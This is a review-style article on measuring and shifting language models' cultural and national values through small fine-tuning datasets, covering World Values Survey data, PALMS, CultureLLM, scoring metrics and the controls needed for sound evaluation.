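# Fitting language models to national and cultural values with small fine-tuning datasets

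## What it means to give a language model a country's values

People in almost every country ask large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek about family, work, religion and politics. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the leading models. Governments, firms and university groups elsewhere often want a model whose answers suit their own society, but very few can afford to build one from scratch, so they train an existing model further on a small set of examples. Adapting a model to a country's language, law, norms or values is called localization. Cultural value alignment is a narrower term for how closely a model's value judgments match the spread of judgments among members of a given culture.

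A man in Egypt whose widowed mother can no longer live alone asks a chatbot, in Arabic, how the family should care for her. Further training could change four things in the answer. *Fluency* is the quality of the Arabic, including its grammar and idiom and whether it reads like the writing of someone from Cairo or like a translation. *Cultural knowledge* covers facts, such as the cost of home nursing or Islamic teachings about parents. *Awareness of norms* is an understanding of what the people around him expect, so that the answer mentions, for example, that his uncles may see a care home as a disgrace. The *value judgment* is how much weight the answer gives a son's duty against his career, his wife's wishes and his mother's independence, and what it recommends.

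A model's values have not changed if it answers in perfect Arabic, gets the costs right and warns him about the uncles, but then advises him to put his own wellbeing first, as a counsellor in California might. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviewed more than fifty papers and found throughout that a model can be fluent in many languages and still mishandle local norms or favour one dominant worldview. Researchers also rarely observe culture directly, relying instead on proxies such as nationality, prompt language or survey answers.

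A model can be adapted to a language without moving much closer to the values of the people who speak it. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compares models' answers with those of survey respondents in Egypt and the United States, using a score that gives partial credit for near misses. AceGPT-Chat, an Arabic adaptation of Meta's Llama 2, scored 47.8 against the Egyptians and 52.8 against the Americans. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 scored 46.3 and 63.1. The comparison is rough because the two chat models were trained differently, but the Arabic model agreed much less with Americans and hardly any more with Egyptians.

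### How further training works, and how small is small

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the real continuation more likely. The model gets most of its grammar and facts from this stage, along with traces of the writers' opinions.

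Supervised fine-tuning continues the process on example prompts paired with desired answers. An example for the Egyptian son would pair his question with a reply that somebody in Egypt wrote or approved. Preference training instead uses pairs or rankings of answers. If one reply suggests a care home and another suggests that the mother move in, an annotator marks the one they prefer. Training then makes that kind of reply more likely, which brings the annotator's own values into the model whether or not anybody intended it.

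Either method can adjust all the model's weights or use a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter. With an adapter, engineers freeze the original model and train only a small set of added weights, so a university group can do the work with one good graphics processor.

A "small" dataset here has between a few dozen and tens of thousands of examples, far fewer than developers use to turn a pretrained model into a general assistant. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) used 80 examples. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used fewer than 1,200 training pairs, and each run took under fifteen minutes on a single processor.

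### The World Values Survey

Training a model towards a country's values requires a record of those values. The usual choice is the World Values Survey (WVS), which social scientists have run in waves since 1981. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) describes the seventh wave, for which interviewers questioned 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories between 2017 and 2022. They asked everyone the same 290 questions and added some in particular regions. About thirty of the 290 record details such as sex, age, religion and income. The rest cover twelve subjects, including happiness, trust, social norms and economic values.

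In a typical item, respondents rate how important leisure time is in their life, from 1 ("Very important") to 4 ("Not at all important"). Other items, such as one on whether abortion is ever justifiable, use a ten-point scale.

People in the same country answer survey questions differently, so a survey gives a distribution of answers to each question, which researchers can compare with the distribution of a model's answers. An average can hide these differences. Suppose a survey asks about duty to one's parents on a four-point scale. If half the people in one country choose 1 and the other half choose 4, the average is 2.5. The average is the same in a second country where people are evenly split between 2 and 3, although opinion there is much less divided. A model that learned only the average would express a moderate view that nobody in the first country holds. The distribution also varies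 within a country, such as between town and countryside or between people with and without a university degree.

Zhao and colleagues turned this one survey wave into more than 20 million examples, each pairing a respondent's background and a question with the answer that person gave. A small training set can include only a tiny fraction of them. The researchers also caution that values change over time, that the survey covers only a sample of people, and that a deployed model should not always tie its answers to a user's demographics, because doing so risks stereotyping.

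### The values already in the model

The usual argument for localizing a model is that it already reflects some group's values. The best-known evidence comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The researchers told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o in the paper's later version, to respond as an average human being and asked each one ten survey questions. They placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to plot countries along two axes. One axis runs from survival values (security first) to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns trust in other people, petitions and homosexuality to the first axis, and God, obedience and abortion to the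 second.

All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models agreed closely on the self-expression axis but were spread out along the secular axis. Tao and colleagues speculate that the causes may include the English prompts, the mix of training text and the values of American development teams. Naming a country in the prompt narrowed the gap for most countries, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it does better than this simpler method.

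Those models are now outdated, but the lean also appears in models tested since. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two left too many questions unanswered to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, all fell in the self-expression half. Most of the panel consists of small open models from around 2024. The newest by some margin, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed a much milder lean than GPT-4o (1.28 on that axis against 3.66). Nguyen and Ahmad also found that changing the tone of the instructions while keeping the question the same could move a model by 2.4 units, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Jordan. The direction of the lean looks reliable, but the exact coordinates look much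 less so.

Results from a different questionnaire are less consistent. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores a culture on six dimensions, such as individualism and deference to hierarchy. The paper compared eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with six countries. Five models were closest to the United States. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, an odd result that is hard to interpret with only six countries in the comparison. The models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were furthest from China.

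"Western by default" is a fair summary of the average model, but it doesn't reliably predict the values of a particular model in a particular language. Even models from the same developer can differ. The investor Tunguz, relaying a 2026 test by *The Economist*, notes that two DeepSeek models sit at opposite ends of the axis between religious and secular values. The language of the prompt also matters. In *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), all six models leaned towards American values when prompted in English, five did so in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

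Survey answers also differ from what the Egyptian son would read. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, came closer by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, filial duty among them, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models graded the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average it was 0.76 points more individualist than WVS answers from the same countries, with Japan as the only exception. The size of that gap is doubtful, though. The paper labels question 45 of the survey "divorce" and question 71 "authority", but in the wave 7 questionnaire, question 45 is about greater respect for authority and question 71 is about confidence in the government. If those numbers show which answers went into the comparison, the paper compared some of the advice with answers to the wrong questions.

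### PALMS and its eighty examples

The hope that a few dozen examples could change a model's values goes back to Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI. They used GPT-3, which at that point was a raw text predictor with no training as an assistant. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each, drawing on American law and international human rights law. On relationships, for example, their position was to oppose violations of trust and otherwise leave standards to the people involved and their culture.

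Next the researchers wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco does not build more housing. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", were on topics GPT-3 had handled badly. A professional writer composed answers of 40 to 340 words, and the researchers checked them against the position statements. One of the researchers had written an earlier batch herself, but its prose was poor, and so was the output of the model trained on it. They trained GPT-3 only on the questions and answers, not on the position statements. OpenAI put the size of the whole set at about 120 kilobytes.

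Solaiman and Dennison trained versions of GPT-3 from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (another word for weights). For comparison they kept the originals, and they trained a control group on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia with no chosen stance. Then they put 40 new questions to every model and had paid raters, who did not know which model had produced which answer, score each reply from 1 to 5 for its match with the intended position. The largest model's average scores were:

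| Topic | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

That is an average rise of about one point from 80 examples, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning changed most of the largest model's scores on arithmetic, trivia and similar tests by no more than one percentage point. The model had not simply memorized replies, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set.

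It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from a change in values. A model trained only to predict text often strays from the question, so one that has just learned to answer questions will score better with raters whatever its values. The training set and the test both used questions and answers, but the control passages were ordinary prose, so comparison with the control group cannot separate this effect from a change in values.

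A similar problem affects the paper's estimate that about 60 examples are enough. Solaiman and Dennison based it on when punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question levelled off, which are all matters of form. They did not test how many examples a model needs to learn a value judgment.

*PALMS* pushed an English-language model towards positions that were already common in its pretraining text. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the method worked for this reason, with the 80 examples drawing out what the model had already learned, and they warned that it might struggle with cultures that have left less text. A reply the following year, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), called small targeted datasets promising but pointed out that the process takes labour and money. It also asked whose values the engineers, writers and raters bring to the process.

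The Egyptian son's question is a much harder test than anything in *PALMS*. Fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand local examples might improve a model's Arabic and teach it the right facts about nursing costs without changing its advice about his mother. Or the advice might change and begin to vary as opinion in Egypt does. How much do small datasets change a model's values in culturally specific ways, beyond improving its command of the language?

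## How a change in values is measured

To find out whether training has moved a model towards Egyptian opinion, researchers usually ask it survey questions before and after training, then compare both sets of answers with Egyptians' own survey answers. This involves many small choices about prompts, sampling and scoring, some of which can shift the model's answers by as much as the real difference between two countries.

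### From a survey question to a set of answers

Suppose a survey asks people how much they agree that adults must look after their ageing parents, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Researchers turn this into a prompt that gives the statement and the four options and asks the model to reply with a number. Most add a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person of a stated country, age, sex and education. Czolgowski and Iyasele used 63 personas, one of them an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They left out any persona that matched fewer than ten people in the World Values Survey.

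Researchers can learn almost nothing about the distribution of a model's answers from one reply, so they usually ask the same question many times with random sampling and count how often each answer appears. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked 100 times per persona. With an open model, researchers can more quickly read the probability the model gives to "1", "2", "3" or "4" as its next word. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, warns that findings from a single word may not hold for longer replies.

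Researchers can also ask the model directly what percentage of Egyptians would choose each option. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, whose work Czolgowski and Iyasele review, found that this method gave the closest match to the distribution of human answers. They also found that models that could describe a group's opinions often failed to reproduce them when giving one answer at a time. A good score on the direct question is therefore evidence of cultural knowledge, but it doesn't show how the model itself would judge a case. Persona prompts have some of the same limitation, because playing an Egyptian is a different task from advising one.

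### The distance between two distributions

The usual score is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution of answers must be moved along the scale to become another. For each option except the last, take the share of people who chose that option or a lower one, and the same share for the model. Add up the gaps between the two and divide by the number of options minus one:

W = ( |F(1) − G(1)| + … + |F(K−1) − G(K−1)| ) / (K − 1)

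Here F(k) is the share of people answering k or lower, G(k) is the same share for the model, and K is the number of options. The division scales the score to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that everybody answers at one end of the scale and the model always answers at the other.

Suppose 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of people choose options 1 to 4. The running totals for the first three options are then 10, 30 and 60 percent. A model with the reverse distribution (40, 30, 20 and 10 percent) has running totals of 40, 70 and 90 percent. The gaps between the two sets of totals are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and their average is 0.33.

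A model that always answers 4, the most common human choice, also scores 0.33. Its running totals are all zero, so the gaps are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, which again add up to 1.00. The distance is therefore the same for a model that reverses public opinion and one that leaves out everyone outside the largest group.

Zhao and colleagues rejected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, because it ignores the order of the options. If every person answers 1, a model that always answers 2 gets the same divergence as a model that always answers 10.

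The human survey data also contain sampling error. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that the 95 percent confidence interval around the distance was roughly 0.30 wide when a persona matched only about ten survey respondents, and under 0.05 wide when it matched more than 300. An improvement of 0.05 for elderly villagers with little schooling could easily be due to which villagers the interviewers happened to meet.

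### Partial credit, and differences between personas

Soft accuracy compares answers one pair at a time. It gives partial credit when an answer on an ordered scale is near the human one. In Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, the formula for answers a and b on a scale with K options is:

soft accuracy = 1 − |a − b| / (K − 1)

On a four-point scale, a model that answers 3 where the person answered 4 scores 0.67. When the options have no order, such as a choice between political goals, an exact match scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. The overall alignment score is the average over all questions and personas.

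This causes a problem when one persona fits many people who disagree. The table pairs each model reply with a randomly chosen person from the same 10–20–30–40 population.

| The model's answers | Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | Average soft accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the people | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Evenly spread over all four options | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Always 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
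| Always 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Reverse distribution | 0.33 | 0.53 |

A model that reproduces public opinion perfectly gets a lower soft accuracy than a model that always answers 3, because 3 is never far from anyone's answer. This happens because personas come nowhere near determining what each person thinks. Hu and Collier, in another study that Czolgowski and Iyasele review, found that traits like age, sex and education explain less than 10 percent of the variation in most subjective judgments. Soft accuracy can therefore rise after training just because the model has stopped giving minority opinions.

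Zhang and colleagues therefore add a diversity score, which measures how much a model's answers differ between personas from different cultures. For each question and each pair of personas, they subtract the soft accuracy between the two answers from 1, then average the results. If the model answers 4 as a Nigerian and 2 as an Australian on a four-point scale, the soft accuracy is 0.33 and the pair contributes 0.67 for that question.

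The real survey respondents have a diversity score of 37.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, and every model the researchers fine-tuned scored far lower. A higher score isn't always better, because a model that picked its answers at random on four-point questions would score about 42. The score is therefore informative only alongside the human value and a measure of agreement.

A model whose answers vary little between countries can also look well suited to some of them. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were very close together, near the middle of almost every scale. Such a model will score well on a country whose people hold moderate opinions, even if it has learned nothing about that country.

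### Does each adapter do best at home?

Training that teaches a model something specific to Korea should help it more on Korean material than on Arabic material. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) based their distinctiveness score, or C-DIST, on this idea. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each culture and ran every adapter on every culture's test, which involved judging whether texts were offensive by local standards. Each result is an F1 score, which combines the share of offensive texts the model catches with the share of texts it flags that are in fact offensive.

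To get C-DIST, take each adapter's score on its own culture's test and divide it by the best score that any adapter achieved on that test. Then average over the cultures. With invented scores for two cultures:

| | Arabic test | Korean test |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic adapter | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Korean adapter | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The Arabic adapter has the highest score on the Arabic test, 0.60, so its ratio is 0.60 / 0.60 = 1. The Korean adapter scores 0.40 on the Korean test, where the Arabic adapter scores 0.50, so the Korean adapter's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. C-DIST is the average of the two ratios, 0.9.

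Adilazuarda and colleagues treat a C-DIST of 1.0 as the ideal and a lower score as a sign that cultures have interfered with each other or merged. A low score does show that some adapter is beaten on its own culture's test, but a high score may mean only that all the adapters are the same. If the Arabic and Korean adapters both scored 0.50 on the Arabic test and 0.40 on the Korean one, each would tie for best on its own test, and C-DIST would be 1.0. It would help to also publish the margin by which each adapter wins or loses on its own test, which in the table is a win by 0.15 for the Arabic adapter and a loss by 0.10 for the Korean one.

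### Controls

If a model's distance from Egyptian answers falls from 0.30 to 0.20 after training, the drop could have several explanations other than a change in values, and each needs its own control.

If the same questions appear in training and in the test, a model can do well by recalling memorized answers, such as that most Egyptians chose 4. Researchers should therefore keep the test questions, and any closely related ones, out of the training set. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested their models on the importance of God and removed every question about religion from the training data. Zhang and colleagues separated the respondents instead, training on 20 people per country and testing on others, but they used the same topics for both. This control is weaker because a good score may only reflect each country's usual answers on those topics.

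An adapter trained on Egyptians' survey answers may bring a model closer to Egyptians only because any survey training would. To check, researchers can train a second adapter on another culture's answers, using the same questions and number of examples. If an adapter trained on Korean answers brings the model just as close to Egyptians, the gain came from practice at answering surveys.

A third possibility is that the model simply gives valid answers more often. Suppose half of a model's valid answers are right, but one in five of its responses is invalid. If invalid responses count as wrong, it scores 40 percent. Training that eliminates them raises the score to 50 percent, even if valid answers are no more accurate than before. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that after training on survey data, invalid responses fell from 21.2 to 10.8 percent for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and from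 11.75 percent to zero for Gemma 2. They concluded that the training improved instruction-following but did not necessarily improve the models' grasp of cultural values.

Discarding invalid answers can remove the questions on which cultures differ most, because models tend to refuse those questions. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, Llama 3.1 8B declined to rate homosexuality or abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt, and the Arabic model AceGPT would not answer about national pride. Czolgowski and Iyasele considered asking about homosexuality and abortion but saw a higher risk of refusals, so they asked about the importance of God instead and got a valid number in all 31,500 queries. Studies should report the rate of invalid answers to each question before and after training.

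The last control is to put the untrained model through the same test with a good prompt.

### How far a prompt gets without training

Tao and colleagues used cultural prompting, which means naming a country in the prompt. With the later GPT models, it narrowed the gap for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

Luther and Brown also tested their eight models with no country in the prompt and then with each country named. In both cases, they added up each model's distances on Hofstede's dimensions from China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Naming the country reduced the total for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 points to 792, a drop of 24 percent. Luther and Brown give 31 percent, apparently because they divided by the smaller total. They report improvements of 16.7 percent for GPT-5 and 12.75 percent for Claude Opus 4. If they calculated those the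 same way, the correct figures are about 14 and 11 percent.

The results were modest and uneven. Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of six cases, and its total distance rose by 27 percent. Across all eight models, naming India cut the distance from India by 22 percent, while naming France increased the distance from France by 14 percent. Every model told to answer for France ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5 was closer to the American scores when it answered as France (74.7 points away) than when it answered as the United States (82.8).

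A carelessly written prompt is a weak baseline that makes fine-tuning look more effective than it is. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) steered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, towards 15 countries. With a standard prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of different nationalities were from each other. With a prompt that software had tuned on half of the questions, using real human answers as examples, the ratio fell to 1.94. This improvement came from prompting alone, using the same kind of survey data that a fine-tuning study would train on.

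Even at 1.94, a nation's opinions were closer to those of people in another country than to the answers of a model told to imitate that nation. Part of that gap may come from the method. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, so a model answering on a four-point scale had to pick one whole number. National averages fall between whole numbers and tend to lie close together.

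### Unstable answers

All these scores assume that a model has a fairly steady answer to measure. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cast early doubt on that assumption, using a popular online quiz of 62 political propositions that offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier papers that used the quiz on language models forced the model to choose. Without being forced, three of four GPT versions never gave a valid answer, mostly responding that they had no opinions.

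The researchers then required the model to choose an answer and varied the prompt's opening words, asking for its "view" in one version and its "thoughts" in another. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and its position on the quiz's chart moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's position and Donald Trump's.

Khan and colleagues found that the layout of a survey question affected the answers of the leading models of late 2024. They put 180 opinion questions to the models and changed only the layout, listing the options in ascending or descending order and asking for either the number or the text of an option. The average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in their human data, which was 0.114 on a scale of 0 to 1. A study that lists the options in one order before training and in the other order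 afterwards could therefore report a cultural shift that never happened.

Khan and colleagues also showed that leaving out an answer option can make a model appear to hold a value. An earlier study had asked GPT-4o to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking without a neutral option, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that forced choices between two options give more coherent results than questionnaires. The GPT-4o result suggests that some of this coherence may come from not letting the model give a neutral answer.

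Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions and compared these groups with those based on all six. The groupings matched at close to chance level, both for real national data and for the models' answers. So if a model's answers about religion become more like Egyptians' answers, that is poor evidence of how it will answer questions about work or authority.

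More recent models still have this problem. Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise in each model's answers, from random sampling and from rewording, with the spread between models on the same question. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the steadier models on most questions, changed its original rating of homosexuality under 25 of 29 alternative prompts.

### What averaging can repair

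Researchers can avoid relying on a single answer by sampling a model many times under many wordings, much as pollsters interview a thousand people. Khan and colleagues ran each query three times at zero temperature, which leaves almost no variation to average over. They accept that survey tests may work in narrower circumstances.

Libovický tested how much sampling helps, using 143 World Values Survey questions and four small open models. He measured the average squared difference between model and human answers, with every scale rescaled to 0–1. About 100 samples were enough for a stable figure, whereas most earlier studies used one to ten.

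When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and always chose its most likely next word, its gap from Americans was 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. With random sampling, its gap from Americans was 0.022, about the same as the gap between two Western countries. Some of the alarming results in this field probably come from treating a model's single most likely answer as its opinion.

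Libovický varied the sampling and asked for reasoning in some runs, but he did not try many wordings of the same question. Nguyen and Ahmad did, and the models still leaned Western after the results were averaged over ten wordings. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, and friendly and combative instructions both tended to push the models the same way, towards self-expression and secular values. Averaging a thousand samples under a friendly prompt would therefore give a very precise result that was still biased.

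Averaging also doesn't make a model's answers fit together as a person's do. People who want religion to play a larger part in public life are also more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home, but many of them don't. Libovický compared such links between answers across the whole questionnaire. The models were further from people on this measure (1.1 to 2.1) than any two nations were from each other (0.64 to 0.95), because the models' answers were too strongly linked. The Mistral setup with the best average match to Americans was among those with the stronger links.

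A fine-tuning study has one advantage over a study that tries to place a model on a map, because it needs only the difference between two measurements. If a friendly prompt shifts the model towards self-expression by the same amount before and after training, the prompt's effect cancels out in the difference. It won't cancel out if training changes how the model reacts to prompts, which is quite likely when the training examples are survey questions in a fixed layout. A convincing test would use dozens of wordings, with about 100 samples of each before and after training. It would also include layouts absent from training and questions that don't look like a survey, such as the Egyptian son's request for advice.

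## Turning survey answers into training examples

The cheapest source of training examples about a country's values is the survey that researchers already use as a test. It includes questions, answer options and real people's answers, so nobody has to hire writers or annotators. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) turned fifty questions from the World Values Survey into training sets for nine cultures, then fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for each culture for about six dollars per model. Several later projects used the same method, but a re-examination a year later found that its effect is much smaller than the first results suggested.

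### From one question to eleven examples

Li and colleagues picked the fifty questions by hand, after consulting cultural experts and language models. One is whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is the problem the Egyptian son faces. But sixteen of the questions are about conditions where respondents live rather than their values, such as how often robberies or drug sales happen in the neighbourhood, or whether officials count votes fairly. Training a model on Iraqis' answers to these sixteen gives it information about Iraq, but no reason to judge anything differently.

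One of the survey statements reads "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud". It enters the Arabic model's training set in five steps:

1. The researchers write it as a multiple-choice question with four options, from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree).
2. They attach the culture's average answer. For Arabic they average the answers from Jordan and Iraq. If the result is close to 1, the desired answer is "Strongly agree".
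3. GPT-4 writes new versions of the sentence with a different structure and the same meaning.
4. An older language model, BERT, converts the original and each new version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The researchers keep a new version only if its similarity to the original is above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. They aim for five versions per question.
5. Software finds the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each version, GPT-4 suggests synonyms for them, and the similarity filter runs again. Each version yields two final sentences.

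The question has now become eleven examples, the original and ten rewordings, all with the same answer. Fifty questions give about 550 examples.

The filter is not very strict. One rewording that Li and colleagues present as a success describes a goal "to bring vanity to my parents". The reworded question keeps the original question's answer, so the Arabic model may learn that Arabs want to make their parents vain. Most rewordings are probably better. Fifty people who had studied English rated a sample of 100 pairs for similarity, with an average score of 4.60 out of 5.

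Li and colleagues also varied the number of rewordings. Training on only the fifty original questions helped on some tests and hurt on others, including the Korean ones. Results were best with 500 rewordings and worse with 1,000. The rewordings contain no new information about what Jordanians or Koreans think, because each one reuses the original question's answer. The model may have learned the fifty answers more thoroughly, or it may just have had more practice at giving short, definite answers.

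### The average answer as a target

The second step, attaching an average, most affects what the model can learn. Suppose 60 percent of people strongly agree with a statement, 30 percent agree, 8 percent disagree and 2 percent strongly disagree. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), the average is 1.52. This rounds to 2, or "agree", so the model learns an answer that only 30 percent of people gave.

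Training also removes the disagreement. Supervised fine-tuning reduces a quantity called the loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired answer. The loss reaches its minimum of zero only when p is 1. Training on eleven examples with the same answer therefore pushes the model toward giving that answer every time, regardless of how many people in the population would answer differently. Training on the whole distribution of answers avoids this particular problem. In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the loss of diversity they try to prevent "mean collapse".

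Rounding can also erase differences between cultures. Countries averaging 1.6 and 2.4 both get the label "agree", so their models train on identical examples for that question. Countries averaging 2.4 and 2.6 get different labels, although their answers hardly differ on average. A Turkish training set differs from a Korean one only in its fifty labels, and some of those will be the same. *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a paper from September 2026, makes a stronger claim in its full title, that survey fine-tuning erases cross-cultural variance.

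Averaging answers across countries is a further simplification. Li and colleagues use languages as stand-ins for cultures, so their Spanish model combines Mexico and Argentina. They compared the countries' answers by hand before merging them, and they accept that large differences would call for separate models. Even so, the Egyptian son would be talking to an Arabic model trained on answers from Jordanians and Iraqis.

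The average is simple, varies much less than any one respondent's answer, and preserves the largest differences between countries. For example, the label for whether men make better political leaders than women is "Strongly agree" for the Arabic model and "Disagree" for the American one. If fifty labels can change a model's answers at all, they should be able to do so on a question where countries differ this much.

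### What the first tests found

Li and colleagues tested their models on 59 existing test sets rather than on survey questions. The sets held 68,607 items, mostly social media posts and comments that human annotators had labelled as offensive, hateful, threatening, biased and so on. They reasoned from a psychological theory that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour. If so, a model that has learned Arab attitudes should also judge an Arabic insult as an Arab would.

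On average, the nine specialised models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 percent and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5 percent, and came close to GPT-4. A single model trained on all nine cultures' answers gained a little over 4 percent. The Korean model showed no clear improvement. Training on the English data worked better than training on translations of it, so practice in the local language cannot explain the gains.

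These were strong results for 2024, but other details in the paper suggest that much of the gain had little to do with culture. Li and colleagues compared the models' replies and noticed that GPT-3.5 often discussed several points of view or declined to judge a sentence without more context, while the fine-tuned models gave clear opinions. A model can score much higher on a test that accepts only "offensive" or "not offensive" by becoming more willing to answer.

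Li and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on the survey answers from nine cultures. The average score on the cultural tests rose from 39.1 to 40.9. To check that training hadn't damaged the models' general abilities, they also tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The average there rose from 51.2 to 53.3, a slightly larger gain than on the cultural tests. The researchers suggest that cultural data and general reasoning may have some hidden connection, but it seems more likely that the models got better at answering in the required form.

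They also ran one test of longer answers. GPT-4 wrote 65 open questions on the survey's topics, and Gemini Pro judged whether GPT-3.5's reply or the fine-tuned model's better fitted the culture. The fine-tuned model won for all nine cultures except Turkish. Its biggest lead was in Korean, where the other tests had found no clear gain. However, Gemini Pro may have been biased toward direct replies over hedged ones, and no Koreans checked its choices.

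### Is offensiveness a fair test of values?

These tests are poor evidence about values, though they have some merit. What counts as an insult depends on local norms, and companies need models that can moderate comments in many languages. The posts are real, and people who read the language labelled most of them.

Some of the test sets have almost nothing to do with values. The Arabic, Chinese and Turkish collections include spam detection, which doesn't require any opinion about God or family. Li and colleagues argue that the survey can help because cultures differ in how they communicate and regard privacy, but none of their fifty questions is about advertising or junk mail. One of the six Korean test sets consists of English posts from Reddit, from which we can learn very little about Korea.

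The labels are also less certain than a single score implies. Two experts labelled the same 469 German posts about refugees, and Li and colleagues count each expert's labels as a separate test set. Wherever the experts disagreed, a model must be wrong on one of the two. The team that collected the posts had concluded that hate speech ratings were not very reliable. In general, the labels reflect the instructions and opinions of a few annotators, while the survey samples the whole population.

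A successful change in values could lower the score. Suppose training moves the Arabic model towards the view that men make better political leaders. The model might then be less likely to flag a sexist joke that the annotators had marked as hateful. This would count as an error on the test, although the model had learned what the survey labels taught it. So the score is weak evidence of whether a model's values have changed.

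### The re-examination with open models

Adilazuarda and colleagues used the same method and the same 59 test sets, but examined the effects of training more closely. They added Greek to the nine cultures and used four small open models from 2024: the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared each culture's adapter with the same model without the adapter, prompted to act as a chatbot from that country.

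| Model | Average F1, prompt only | Average F1 after survey training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 23.77 | 27.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 30.00 | 27.98 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 40.43 | 39.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 49.13 | 48.49 |

On average, survey training helped only the base model, which had no earlier training as an assistant. It made all three chat models, the kind people use, slightly worse. Results varied widely between cultures. The base model improved on Arabic (from 11.96 to 17.22) and Korean (26.14 to 32.65) but got worse on Greek and Spanish. The Llama chat model's score on the Spanish tests fell from 39.14 to 25.85, which accounts for about two-thirds of its overall decline.

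Part of the base model's gain came from giving fewer invalid answers. These fell from 20.1 to 14.7 percent, so it gave a usable answer about 7 percent more often. If its valid answers had stayed as good, that alone would have raised the score from 23.8 to roughly 25.4, nearly half of the improvement. This is a rough estimate, because F1 does not rise in strict proportion to the number of valid answers. The chat version's invalid answers fell by half but its score still dropped, so its valid answers must have been less accurate after training.

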